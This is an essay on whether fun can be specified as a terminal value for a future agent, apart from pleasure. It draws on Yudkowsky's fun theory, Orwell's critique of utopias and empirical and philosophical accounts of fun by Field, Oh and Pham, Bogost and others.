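# Fun as a Terminal Value: What It Could Mean for a Future Agent, and Whether It Can Be Specified Without Pleasure

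## What does it mean to make fun a terminal value?

In ethics, a terminal value is something that a person or other agent values for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Philosophers also call this "intrinsic" or "final" value. Pleasure, knowledge and friendship are common candidates, and fun is a less common one. Fun entered the discussion mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and the long-term future, who from 2002 onwards used the word for what would make a very long and very capable life worth living. He called the attempt to describe it "fun theory". The word has since referred to a feeling, a kind of activity, the pursuit of goals, and sometimes everything worth having. Making fun a terminal value would mean something quite different in each case.

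### Means and ends

Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia because he wants her to live. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would want her to live just as much as before. The penicillin has instrumental value to him because he values it only for what he expects it to do, while her life has terminal value because he values it for its own sake.

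"Terminal" does not mean "supreme". Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep and withhold the drug. It would be odd to conclude that he had never valued her life for its own sake, and Yudkowsky uses a stripped-down model of a decision to explain why the conclusion does not follow. The model has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability P for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of the outcome times its probability:

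EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Let U be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and let P, the brother's estimate of her chance of living, be 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so he gives it. U represents his terminal values. The instrumental value of penicillin depends on P, so it changes when his beliefs about penicillin change, even though U stays the same. In the black hole case, "she recovers and the Earth is gone" is a single outcome, and its utility can be very low even though her recovery still counts in its favour. A terminal value is one term in the evaluation of a whole outcome, and other terms can outweigh it.

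An employer who pays for a games evening because rested staff work better values fun instrumentally, and would cancel the evening if a cheap pill rested them just as well. Someone who values fun terminally thinks a future is better for containing fun, even if the fun leads to nothing else. A terminal value need not outweigh every other value, so the same person might still leave a party to drive a friend to hospital.

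A terminal value need not concern anybody's feelings. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that people care only about their own states of mind, so that even a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck acted for a feeling of her own, the importance she attached to the choice. Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher has confused the cause of the action with its aim. A thought in the mother's head made her jump, but the thought was about her son, and she was aiming for a future in which he lives, not one in which she believes he does. This argument leaves open whether fun, in particular, is a feeling.

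### Three theories of a good life

Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when she gets it. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she doesn't want them.

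Theories of well-being treat fun differently. A hedonist may value fun as a source of pleasure, but then pleasure is the terminal value and fun is a means to it. If fun is simply a kind of pleasure, the new word adds little. For a desire theorist, fun matters to each person to the extent that they want it. An objective-list theorist can include fun as one item beside friendship and knowledge, or use "fun" as a name for the whole list. Yudkowsky came to use the word in a way close to the latter.

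### The worry about boredom

Yudkowsky began with a web page, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), dated 25 January. The "singularity" is the point at which some writers expect minds more intelligent than any human's to come into being. *Singularity Fun Theory* opens by asking how much fun there is in the universe, whether eternal life would be boring, and whether "we" will ever run out of fun. People around Yudkowsky were seriously asking such questions. On a mailing list, one correspondent asked what would be left to do once every atom was in use and no new physics was within reach. Another suggested making art until it grew uninteresting and then pressing "suspend" until one's protons decayed. In *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), Yudkowsky replied, "You have fun", and linked to his page.

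Yudkowsky's argument is more modest than its title. To answer someone who thinks that endless life must end in boredom, he needed only one kind of fun that never runs out and that involves neither blind repetition nor drugged bliss. He proposed emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new and difficult problems, and said that other kinds of fun might exist. If the example works, it answers the objection about boredom, but it doesn't establish what else a good future should contain, so it is far from a full account of what to value. Yudkowsky also allowed that if an objective morality existed, fun might have nothing to do with it.

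Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009, and the old page now carries a notice that the series has replaced it. By then he had a clearer opponent, and in his guide to the series he complains that conservatives routinely use the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against longer lives, against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and occasionally against the Enlightenment hope of a better future. A contributor named PeerInfinity copied the guide into the wiki of LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded.

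Yudkowsky also had a better critic to answer in George Orwell, who published an article in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* at Christmas 1943 under the name "John Freeman". Yudkowsky cites it as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. Orwell complains that nobody has managed to describe permanent happiness in a way that makes readers want it. He compares the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. H. G. Wells abolishes war, poverty, disease and overwork, but hardly anyone would want to live in the result. Swift was a skilled satirist, but the noble, reasonable horses he invented are dreary and mostly concerned with avoiding fuss. Christian preachers describe Hell in detail but fall back on words like "bliss" for Heaven. Dickens's Cratchits, by contrast, are convincingly happy over their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough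 to eat.

Orwell's argument contains two claims, that writers cannot describe lasting happiness and that lasting happiness is impossible, and most of his evidence supports only the first. Writers may fail because stories depend on trouble, or because readers have never known life without hardship and have little to compare a happier one with. Neither explanation shows that lasting happiness is impossible. But Orwell also cites an example from Voltaire, of a king and his mistress who are "always happy" in an endless round of feasting, drinking, hunting and love-making. That life is easy to picture, yet one expects to be sick of it within weeks. If enjoyment depends on contrast with hunger, fear and fatigue, then a world that abolished them would lose enjoyment too, however well a writer described it.

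Orwell's solution was to stop aiming at happiness. He thought the real goal of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and that detailed prophecy was a waste of time. Yudkowsky agrees with much of Orwell's diagnosis but rejects his advice. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his January 2009 summary of the series, he tells would-be utopian writers to picture an ordinary day in the life of someone who has got used to living there. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear of golden streets and no more work, but might not find them much fun two months later. On this view, the failed utopias are badly designed, mainly because they offer too little challenge and novelty, and a better designer could fix them. Whether this answers the case of Voltaire's king depends on whether challenge and novelty can supply the contrast that hardship once did. Orwell did not consider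 this possibility and gives no reason to rule it out.

### Narrow fun and broad fun

Orwell writes about "happiness" in the article, and the word "fun" appears in its title. The literature often shifts between meanings in this way, and the most important shift is between two senses of "fun" itself.

"Fun" can be meant in a narrow or a broad sense. Narrow fun is the everyday quality that a good game or party has and a duty or a nap lacks. Broad fun is everything that makes a life worth living. Yudkowsky meant something close to narrow fun in 2002, when he described his problem-solving as "fun" in the sense that people intuitively understand. By 2009 the broad sense fits his usage better, because his guide to the series presents fun theory as a way to see that *eudaimonia*, Greek for a flourishing life, is complicated and has many parts. LessWrong's *Fun theory*, an older wiki entry, uses both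 senses within a few paragraphs. It first defines fun as the opposite of boredom, then lists what people need for a fulfilled life: aesthetic stimulation, pleasure, love, social interaction, learning, challenge "and much more". The list goes beyond the definition, since love, for example, is not the opposite of boredom. A later version, LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, keeps the list and drops the definition.

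A claim about fun can be true in the narrow sense and false in the broad one, or the reverse. One of Yudkowsky's 31 laws is that one great video game after another "does not make a life story", because nothing in such a life has lasting consequences. The player has narrow fun every day, but if Yudkowsky is right, the life still falls short of broad fun. A reader objected in the comments that players can carry things over from one virtual experience to the next, learn from them and talk about them. That may well be so, but it makes up the shortfall by adding learning and company, not by making the games more fun. Conversely, a daughter who sits up through the night with her dying father may be doing one of the things that make her life worth living, but it would be grotesque to call the night fun in the everyday sense.

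The claim that fun is the only terminal value is close to a truism if "fun" is meant broadly, as whatever makes a life worth living. The only thing left to dispute is then whether anything matters besides how lives go. The claim is much bolder if "fun" is meant narrowly, and the night at the bedside already counts against it. Anyone who defends the claim in the broad sense and then draws conclusions about games and parties has switched senses, usually without noticing. At the end of *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky remarks that he had not happened to write about humour, which a theory of narrow fun could hardly have left out. This is a small sign of how broad the word's meaning had become.

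### What a specification is for

A specification of fun is a description that would let an agent rank possible futures correctly by how much fun they contain, even if it didn't share our intuitions. A dictionary definition such as "enjoyment or amusement" is usually enough for people, because they have had fun and only need to know that the word refers to that experience. It wouldn't be enough for an agent that has never had fun, which might be a mind built very differently from ours or just a very literal planner. If the agent looked up "enjoyment", it would find "pleasure", and the entry for "pleasure" would send it back to "enjoyment".

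Specifying fun takes much more than defining it. "The opposite of boredom" is a fair definition in conversation, but someone running from a fire or in dreamless sleep is not bored, and is not having fun either. Minds that can alter themselves raise harder cases. *Singularity Fun Theory* mentions one from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a person modifies himself so that he can happily spend a thousand years carving table legs. By a dictionary definition, this would presumably count as fun, but Yudkowsky lists it among the anxieties that his theory should put to rest. A specification has to either include or exclude it.

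A specification of fun as a terminal value also has to deal in amounts. In the comments on *31 Laws of Fun*, one reader pointed out that nobody could list everything a good world should include, and suggested listing only what to keep out. Another replied that a rule for including or excluding any given item would work better than either list, and that it could also attach conditions, probabilities and relative quantities. Such a rule is close to the utility function in the penicillin example. If fun is to be a terminal value for an agent that does not already understand it, somebody has to write the part of U that takes a whole future and returns a number for the fun in it.

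The stranger in this story was a practical concern for Yudkowsky. In his guide to the series (PeerInfinity's copy), he argues that we should build artificial intelligences with precisely chosen goals because the target is narrow, and an agent with goals picked at random would very probably make a galaxy that looked worthless to us. He also grounds the theory in asking readers whether, on reflection, this is what they would want for themselves and for others. People can use that question to check a specification, but the stranger cannot use it to apply one, because its reflection might return a different answer. People are not wholly reliable checkers either. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* acknowledges that we do not know our own values and can discover them only by error-prone digging, mostly by asking what we would still want if circumstances were different.

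Anyone who proposes fun as a terminal value must specify which activities fun contains, how they relate to the agent, and how much of each there should be. If that specification has to refer to pleasure, then pleasure must be specified too, and a hedonist will ask why we did not start with pleasure. If it does not, we should be able to describe fun to a mind that has never enjoyed anything, and that mind should be able to recognise it.

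## How does fun differ from pleasure in ordinary use?

Most people would call a good meal a pleasure, but few would call it fun. Many people's first example of fun is a roller coaster, even though it frightens its passengers and makes some of them sick. If "fun" were only a casual word for pleasure, people would use it more readily for the meal than for the roller coaster.

If the ride has something besides extra pleasure that the meal lacks, fun could be a terminal value in its own right, not just one of the pleasures a hedonist already counts.

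### A flavour of pleasure

The simplest explanation is that fun is one kind of pleasure, which roller coasters and board games give and dinners don't. Field (2022) says in *Is Fun a Matter of Grammar?* that people who write about fun tend to assume something like this without stating it. He thinks the best candidate for this kind of pleasure is flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in an activity that balances challenge and skill. But a television comedy can be fun without putting anyone in flow, and people absorbed in their jobs can be in flow without calling it fun. By contrast, the psychologist Gayle Privette held in 1983 that flow is always fun, even at work. Field allows that settling the matter might take a survey.

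He also objects that the special feeling has proved hard to describe. This objection is weaker, because pineapple has a distinctive taste even though nobody can describe it to someone who has never eaten one. A better reason to doubt that there is such a feeling is that different kinds of fun don't feel much alike. Laughing at a comedian and riding a roller coaster feel very different. They have little in common except that people like them, and people also like things they wouldn't call fun, such as an ordinary dinner.

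Perhaps fun is the pleasure that respectable people look down on. The leisure researcher Walter Podilchak noticed in 1991 that many people count drinking, fooling around and "doing nothing" as fun. Field replies that eating delicious food is a morally neutral pleasure that people still rarely call fun. Attitudes have also changed. Many Americans distrusted fun before the Second World War, but by 1951 the psychologist Martha Wolfenstein wrote that people felt ashamed of not having enough of it.

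### A rule about the word

Field himself proposes that "fun" marks a kind of sentence rather than naming a feeling. He starts from the linguist Greg Carlson's account of generic sentences. "The sun sets in the west" is generic because nobody could establish it by looking at one time and place, whereas one look is enough to establish the non-generic "The sun is setting in the west." Field claims that when English speakers describe activities, "fun" signals that the sentence is generic, while "enjoyable" and "pleasurable" signal that it isn't. He infers that an activity can be fun only if the very same thing, and not just another thing of the same kind, can happen in more than one region of space and time, whether to one person or several. To be enjoyable, it need only be able to happen once.

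Field relies on his own sense of which words sound right. To him, "fun" sounds right for listening to pop music, going to the movies and playing *World of Warcraft*. It sounds odd for eating chocolate, having a massage and writing books, though "enjoyable" sounds fine for all three. He says that readers may disagree about particular cases.

Board games fit the rule best. Two families can play Monopoly on the same evening in different cities, and both can play again next week, and it is the same game each time. Under the rule, board games can therefore be called "fun", and English speakers accept that use of the word.

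Breakfast is a harder case for the rule. You can't eat the same food twice, so the rule excludes "Having a good breakfast is fun", which does sound odd. But "Having breakfast with friends is fun" sounds fine, even though that food can't be eaten twice either. Field answers that adding the friends turns breakfast into an event that can happen every Tuesday. But people can also eat alone every Tuesday, and scheduling it doesn't make it fun, so the friends seem to make the difference rather than the repetition.

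For the roller coaster, the answer depends on what we count as the same activity. If the activity is riding a certain coaster, thousands of people can do it, so it can be fun. If it is a single two-minute ride, it can happen only once, like drinking a particular cup of coffee. Field gives no general way to choose. Treating all rides on the same coaster as one activity gives the right result, but then a masseur who repeats the same routine on the same table every hour should also be providing fun, and massage is on Field's other list. We seem to need to know which activities are fun before we can apply the rule.

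The last example comes from Alan Dix, who writes about the design of computer systems. Friends sit by a lake, quietly sipping wine, while ducks and swans gather and the light moves over the hills. Dix offers this as enjoyable but not fun. Field says the description is too specific to be generic, and that we can call the evening fun if we redescribe it as "spending time with friends". The friends do and feel exactly the same things under both descriptions, so if he is right, the feeling can't be what makes the word fit. This is his best argument, but a simpler explanation is that Dix's evening probably fails to be fun because it is calm. Suppose the same friends push one another off the jetty in their clothes. That evening is just as unrepeatable, and we can describe it in just as much detail, yet people would call it fun.

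The rule also has trouble with the sentences it is meant to sort. "Eating chocolate is enjoyable" is generic by Carlson's test, since eating a single bar could not establish it, but Field needs it to be non-generic. He suggests that a speaker who says "enjoyable" presumably means a particular occasion, but someone who says that eating chocolate is enjoyable usually doesn't. Conversely, "Last night was fun" is natural English even though it concerns one night.

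Field's analysis is still useful because he distinguishes between using "fun" to describe what an activity is generally like and using it to describe what a person is experiencing now. A video game can be fun even when the person playing it is losing badly and isn't enjoying it. This partly explains the puzzle of the roller coaster, which can be a fun ride for a passenger who is not having fun at the top of the first drop. But on Field's account every fun activity is enjoyable, and he cites Podilchak's surveys, in which people generally agreed.

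### Liberating engagement

Podilchak also drew a stronger conclusion from his surveys, that nobody can have fun alone. Crawford and Brock, in *Just Fun and Games?*, a sociological discussion of video games, report a similar view from the sociologists Gary Alan Fine and Ugo Corte, for whom pleasure is personal and fun is social. This explains the two breakfasts, but not the many people who have fun playing video games by themselves. Perhaps company makes fun more likely but isn't part of what fun is.

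The marketing researchers Oh and Pham (2021) reach roughly that conclusion in *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun*. They argue that fun combines "hedonic engagement", or active immersion in a pleasurable experience, with a sense of liberation, a temporary release from restrictions such as work, parental duty, money worries or a diet. An experience is fun to the extent that it has both. A delicious meal can be very engaging and pleasant but usually doesn't release the diner from a restriction, and paying off a student loan is liberating but not immersive. Novelty, a feeling of connection with others, spontaneity and clear boundaries in time and space all help produce fun, though Oh and Pham don't think any of them is essential.

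Oh and Pham built their theory from 21 long interviews in New York and Las Vegas and 145 written accounts from people they recruited online, about 70,000 words in all, looking for recurring themes. Liberation came up constantly. A retired teacher remembered dancing in nightclubs as "total abandon". A woman who usually avoided sugar described a weekend alone with the television, some Toblerone and her children's Easter candy. Her weekend is a problem for Field, who thinks eating chocolate can't be fun because nobody can eat the same chocolate twice. Oh and Pham can explain the fun as a break from her diet.

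For their second study, they developed rating scales for each part of the theory. They recruited 200 people to write about an experience they had found personally interesting and to rate it, and 188 gave usable answers. They asked for interesting experiences rather than fun ones so that the amount of fun would vary. They analysed the ratings with structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly variables are connected, given a theory of which affects which. The estimated effect on fun was 0.72 for liberation and 0.41 for engagement, and the whole model accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in fun.

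The third study compared fun with happiness. Oh and Pham mean momentary happiness, as in "I'm so happy to see you", and not satisfaction with one's life. Happiness in this sense is usually about something, such as a team's victory, and depends on what the person wanted or expected. It can also last long after the match. Fun belongs to the experience itself and generally stops when the activity does. Oh and Pham had 296 people in the United States and Britain describe either a time when they "really had fun" or a time when they "really felt happy", and rate it on seven-point scales:

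| Average rating | Fun experiences | Happy experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 6.56 | 5.94 |
| Happiness | 6.57 | 6.40 |
| Liberation | 6.22 | 5.86 |
| Engagement | 6.46 | 6.22 |
| Meaningfulness | 6.10 | 6.35 |

The differences in liberation, engagement and meaningfulness are statistically significant but small. In the accompanying model, meaningfulness raised happiness and slightly lowered fun when engagement and liberation were held constant. Engagement had a larger estimated effect on fun than liberation did, the reverse of the second study, so it is unclear which component matters more. The happiness row, which is the most relevant to fun and pleasure, shows that the people describing fun had been at least as happy as the people describing happiness, so the fun episodes were enjoyable.

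The fourth study examined consumption, meaning the use of goods and services. Judges rated how much each experience involved it, without knowing which kind of experience the person had been asked to describe. Among 286 new accounts, about 70 per cent of the fun ones largely or definitely involved consumption, compared with about 30 per cent each of the happy and interesting ones. When other judges rated the 296 accounts from the third study, the gap shrank to 46 per cent against 28. The difference probably reflects where Americans and Britons go for fun more than what fun is. The model in the second study fitted experiences with and without much consumption equally well.

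Oh and Pham collected 541 photographs from members of a consumer panel, 252 of a "fun-filled moment" and 289 of a "happy moment". Coders judged that people were actively engaged in something pleasurable in 29 per cent of the fun pictures and 11 per cent of the happy ones. Alcohol and wide-open mouths, which were used as signs of liberation, were also more common in the fun pictures, while moments that seemed significant to the person were less common. An open mouth is a crude measure of liberation, but the photographs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on how people describe their experiences afterwards.

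None of this shows that fun is possible without enjoyment, because Oh and Pham define engagement, one of fun's components, as immersion in something pleasurable and say that the person does it mainly because it is enjoyable. Their questionnaires are less strict. In the second study, people rated whether the situation felt engaging, whether it absorbed them and whether they felt "in the moment". A man in a furious argument might agree with all three, and even with the liberation item about being able to "let go of things", without having fun. Other liberation items, such as "I felt carefree", are hard to agree with in a bad mood, so the ratings probably still reflected some pleasantness. To test whether fun requires that pleasantness, researchers would have to study experiences that were absorbing, liberating and unpleasant. Oh and Pham didn't test any such group, and they acknowledge that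 they have yet to vary liberation experimentally while keeping the rest of an activity the same.

If Oh and Pham are right about liberation, Orwell's worry about utopia applies to narrow fun, because people with no duties or diets have nothing to take a break from. But more hardship doesn't reliably lead to more fun. One of the people Oh and Pham interviewed had been homeless since the age of 12, and said she last had fun when she was 10, at a fair with her grandmother. Their interviews suggest that people have fun when they can set their burdens aside for a while, and that some burdens are too severe to allow this.

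### Fun as attention to limits

A world without burdens could still have limits that people choose for themselves. Ian Bogost, a philosopher and video game designer, thinks fun comes from such limits. In *Play Anything* (2016), he describes play as something we do with things such as lawns and footballs, and he titles one chapter "Play Is in Things, Not in You". Berkun's *On The Quest For Fun* reports a talk in which Bogost described how his bored daughter made up a game in a shopping mall of not stepping on the cracks between the tiles. The mall was as dull as before, but she now had a rule to follow and a floor to deal with. *The Paradox of Play* (2016), a reprinted review of his book in Osho News, quotes his description of this kind of fun as "doing what we can with what is given".

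Bogost dislikes the song in *Mary Poppins* about a spoonful of sugar because it treats a chore as something nasty that needs pleasure added to it. He thinks we should look for the fun in the chore itself. Science Friday's *Ignore Mary Poppins Find Fun in the Medicine*, the summary of a 2016 radio interview with him, gives the example of making coffee. You can try different roasts, change the ratio of water to grounds and find out what makes a brew bitter. Field lists drinking coffee among things that are enjoyable but not fun, and Bogost's example suggests another reason for including it, which is that there is less to find out in drinking coffee than in making it.

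Bogost writes that "fun is not a feeling" and that the pleasure we get from an activity is not what makes it fun. *What Is Fun?*, a student's course post about the book, applies this idea to the team shooting game *Overwatch*. Most of the student's fun matches were close ones, with immense pressure to perform and teammates yelling, and the student says that close matches can feel like torture. An easy win is boring, though it should be more fun than a close match if fun is the sum of pleasant moments.

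That supports the claim that fun is more than pleasant moments, but it doesn't show that fun needs no pleasure. Bogost's own wording varies. He calls fun "the pleasure of limits", and MacCallum-Stewart (2019), reviewing *Fun, Taste, & Games*, cites him for the definition of fun as "the feeling of finding something new in something familiar". The most sensible reading is that pleasure usually comes with fun but isn't the fun itself, much as a runner's pleasure at winning a race is distinct from the win.

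As an account of the everyday word, however, Bogost's proposal covers too much. *Play Is a Form of Respect* (Cooperman, 2021) describes lectures in which Bogost calls play "deep, respectful attention" and says that when something feels fun, you have given it respect. The daughter at her dying father's bedside gives him that kind of attention without having fun, and a good auditor may do the same for a set of accounts. Bogost is partly trying to change how people think about fun, so he may not mind the mismatch. But English speakers don't use "fun" for attention to limits that is neither pleasant nor playful.

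### Fun and beauty

In *Fun, Taste, & Games*, John Sharp and David Thomas (2019) argue that fun is to play and games what beauty was to art, the goal against which we measure our experiences and interpretations. They define fun, without mentioning pleasure, as the experience of "a person playfully engaging with a situation or object" (quoted in IRLXD's *Books*, a reader's notes on the book).

Crawford and Brock divide fun into three elements. The first is "set-outsideness", in which players put aside ordinary concerns about usefulness and efficiency. It is close to Oh and Pham's liberation. The second is "ludic forms", the things and rules that make up the game. The third is ambiguity, which Crawford and Brock explain with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's example of the playful nip, a bite that is not really a bite. The reader's notes describe ambiguity instead as the challenge of working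 out something you don't yet know. Both explanations apply to a roller coaster, because the ride is a fall that is not really a fall and the passengers don't know exactly how it will feel.

The comparison with beauty helps explain how someone can judge a game fun without enjoying it at the time. A tired visitor can recognise that a painting is beautiful and feel nothing, and a designer who has tested the same level four hundred times can still tell that it is fun. But the comparison does little to separate fun from pleasure, because many philosophers, including Kant, have explained beauty through a kind of pleasure. It also invites an objection from some writers on games, who want to stop treating fun as the only thing worth aiming at, as artists long ago did with beauty. One of them, Bonnie Ruberg, whom Crawford and Brock discuss, argues that a narrow focus on fun overlooks players who take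 pleasure in the parts of games that aren't fun, such as failing. Crawford and Brock also point out, following the sociologist Ben Fincham, that people can play without having fun. So playful engagement is not quite enough for fun, and the obvious thing to add is the player's enjoyment.

### What usage leaves open

As English speakers use the words, a massage can be pleasant from start to finish without being fun, and a tense match can be fun although much of it is unpleasant. But it is easy to exaggerate how unpleasant fun can be. The *Overwatch* player still wants another match, and the frightened passenger is usually also thrilled, or glad to have done it. If a man felt only terror on a roller coaster and no satisfaction afterwards, but said, "That was fun," his friends would assume he was being sarcastic.

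His friends would be right about the English word. But a mind might set itself rules, explore them and drop its other concerns for an hour, all without enjoying any of it. Ordinary usage is a reason not to call that fun, but we can't learn from it whether such a mind is possible, or whether it would be missing anything important.

Ordinary usage also doesn't determine what is worth wanting. Oh and Pham note, from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, that "fun" in the sense of light-hearted enjoyment dates only from the eighteenth century, and its use as an adjective from the nineteenth. Nobody would conclude that good lives were missing something before then. Similarly, people's reluctance to call a massage or a good breakfast fun is no reason to leave either out of a future worth having.

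## What have Yudkowsky and Bostrom said a future full of fun would contain?

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to say what a life that lasts for thousands of years should contain. Yudkowsky starts from a good puzzle and asks what else would keep a mind happily busy forever, while Bostrom starts from pleasure and adds things until the result no longer looks empty. Their lists overlap a good deal, but the two men disagree about how much a life of pleasure alone would be worth.

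### A puzzle with many levels

The only kind of fun Yudkowsky described in 2002 was solving a new and complex problem that breaks down into smaller problems, which break down into still smaller ones. He defended it against two worries about very capable minds. A mind good enough at spotting similarities might come to see every problem as the same problem, and a mind that could inspect all its own workings might see only mechanical steps. Either way, it would be left with what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls "sphexishness", or blind repetition, named after a digger wasp that repeats the same routine however often someone interrupts it.

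Yudkowsky answers the worry about mechanical steps by imagining Carol, who carries out by hand, symbol by symbol, the computation of a superintelligent mind having fun. Carol is soon bored, but the mind she is running isn't. The visual part of your brain does much the same processing every second, and you don't find seeing tedious. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that could watch its own lowest level could switch off boredom there without cheating.

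The worry about similarity is harder, and Yudkowsky works through it with a Rubik's Cube. Someone of ordinary intelligence who has never seen a Cube or anything like it will find solving it for the first time long and difficult, and along the way she will discover ideas that she can use elsewhere. Yudkowsky returned to the example in *Complex Novelty* (2008) and listed some of these ideas. An "operator" is a sequence of turns that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. Parity is why no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces and leave all the others alone. Yudkowsky learned about impossibility as a boy, when he worked at a Cube on and off for months until a library book helped him discover that somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it in an unsolvable position.

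She still has some fun when she scrambles the Cube and solves it again, but less, because she already has the ideas. She can get more fun out of the Cube by inventing a new game with it. *Singularity Fun Theory* suggests one in which somebody gives a solved Cube a few turns and she has to work out how to undo exactly those turns. Her general method is little help, because it would probably solve the Cube by a different and much longer route.

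A human shown a four-dimensional version of the Cube might think it a completely new problem. A "transhuman", meaning a much more capable successor to present-day people, might recognise it as the old Cube and be bored. Yudkowsky writes in *Complex Novelty* that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". That seems to be an argument for staying stupid, and he jokes that a man bored with carving table legs could make himself so dim that every leg was a new challenge.

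A chimpanzee can't have fun with a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand it. The problems that are fun for a given mind are neither trivial nor impossible for it. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, and some that were impossible become merely very hard. Someone who has solved the Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes its turns. Yudkowsky calls the range of fun problems "Fun Space". He thinks it is much larger for humans than for chimpanzees, and hopes it will keep growing as minds improve, though that depends on how fast the supply of learnable problems grows.

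### Getting emotionally involved

Yudkowsky didn't think abstract puzzles alone would be enough to sustain anyone for a million years, so he looked at the human appetite for food to find what else was needed. People can combine tastes, smells and textures into an enormous but finite number of meals, and eating no longer involves the accomplishment of hunting or gathering the food first. He considered several ways to continue anyway, including eating a million bags of crisps in a virtual world without gaining weight, and working through every good meal until none were left. He ranked the second slightly above the first, and put directly switching on the brain's pleasure centre last.

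His own proposal is to redesign the emotions so that they respond to problems as richly as appetite responds to food. The smell, taste and chewing of food each bring their own reward, rather than a single jolt of pleasure in proportion to the calories. Similarly, a mind solving a large problem should feel tension rise as it nears each smaller goal, satisfaction when it gets there, and a lasting joy in finding things out. Without such rewards, the solver's interest would lack the many levels of the problem itself.

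Yudkowsky makes two different claims about this combination. Near the start of *Singularity Fun Theory*, he calls it "a sufficient rather than a necessary definition" of fun. Later, he says that emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of novel problems is necessary and sufficient for an inexhaustible source of philosophically acceptable fun. The two claims are consistent if every other type of fun either runs out or is unacceptable. He argues this for food, and he includes social life in his account by proposing ever more complex games for many players. But he doesn't examine other types of fun, so his argument supports only the weaker claim that the combination is sufficient. For example, a pianist who plays the same sonatas for the love of them might go on indefinitely, and it isn't obvious that she needs new problems to do so.

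Much also depends on what counts as "philosophically acceptable". Yudkowsky allows a mind to switch off boredom with its own lowest-level operations but not boredom with table legs. In 2002 he had no general rule for which such changes a mind may make to itself.

### What ought to bore us

*Complex Novelty* opens with a passage from *Permutation City* that Yudkowsky finds "utterly horrifying". Peer, a man who lives as software, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier he contributed new results to group theory, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Yudkowsky takes the passage to suggest that Peer has run out of better things to do. A reader pointed out that Peer has set a program to change his interests at random, and the quoted passage supports that reading, so his table legs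 are not evidence that fun runs out.

Yudkowsky's main objection still applies after the correction. The latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the previous ones, and he is delighted with it only because he has altered himself to be. Yudkowsky would carve one leg if he could learn something from it. Another reader asked whether he would go on to carve four, "so that you could then make a table", and wanted some respect for the plain pleasure of doing things without an educational excuse.

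Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most damage the future, and says that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. By boredom he means a standing preference for new experience. The unpleasant feeling is only how people notice that this preference has gone unmet.

Yudkowsky thinks people value novelty for its own sake. Evolution presumably gave our ancestors a taste for it because exploring helped them find food and mates, but we now explore even when nothing useful comes of it, much as people who use contraception still want sex. A perfectly efficient planner with some other aim, such as making paperclips, would explore only as long as exploring served that aim, and then repeat the best method forever. A designer of the future would therefore have to include boredom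 on purpose.

Yudkowsky argues that novelty matters at the middle level of generality. Nobody should get bored with breathing or obeying the laws of physics, because these are repetitive by nature and the rest of life depends on them. Nor should anyone get bored with the most general things, such as thinking or caring about other people. He imagines a scientist who grows sick of changing her beliefs in light of evidence and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan instead. Between these extremes are things that should change, such as which problem she is working on. Playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

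He illustrates the top level with a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because every position is different. When it gains the ability to watch its own program, it sees the same routine scoring positions and sorting moves in every game, and it might conclude that it has only ever done one thing. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would spoil everything for him in this way. But he already knows roughly how learning works and hasn't tired of it, and a mind that could edit itself might stop watching the routine.

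One reader proposed a simpler rule, that we don't get bored with things we do only as a means to something else. This fits breathing and also the jumping in Mario, which players hardly notice while trying to reach the end of the level. But someone who works on an assembly line only for the wages can be very bored. Yudkowsky's rule handles this case better, because it implies that somebody should change the job.

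Robin Hanson, the economist on whose blog the series first appeared, raised a more serious objection. He asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people, he wrote, are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money, status and sex keep coming. They want a new car every year and a promotion every two years as signs of status, and don't expect to learn anything from them. Someone replied that such people do learn new things from year to year, and would find life unbearable if it were anywhere near as repetitive as a video game.

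Another commenter defended Hanson's side using video games. Some players can enjoy *Mario Kart*, a racing game, thousands of times, while others need the newest *Final Fantasy*, a series of long adventures. Similarly, bowlers enjoy bowling even if it is boring by Yudkowsky's standard. The commenter argued that a benevolent machine running the future would waste energy by giving people who enjoy repetition *Final Fantasy 777* when they would be just as happy with *Mario Kart 9*. The commenter suggested splitting the resources equally between the two groups. Those who love novelty would use up their half faster and faster, while the others would make theirs last.

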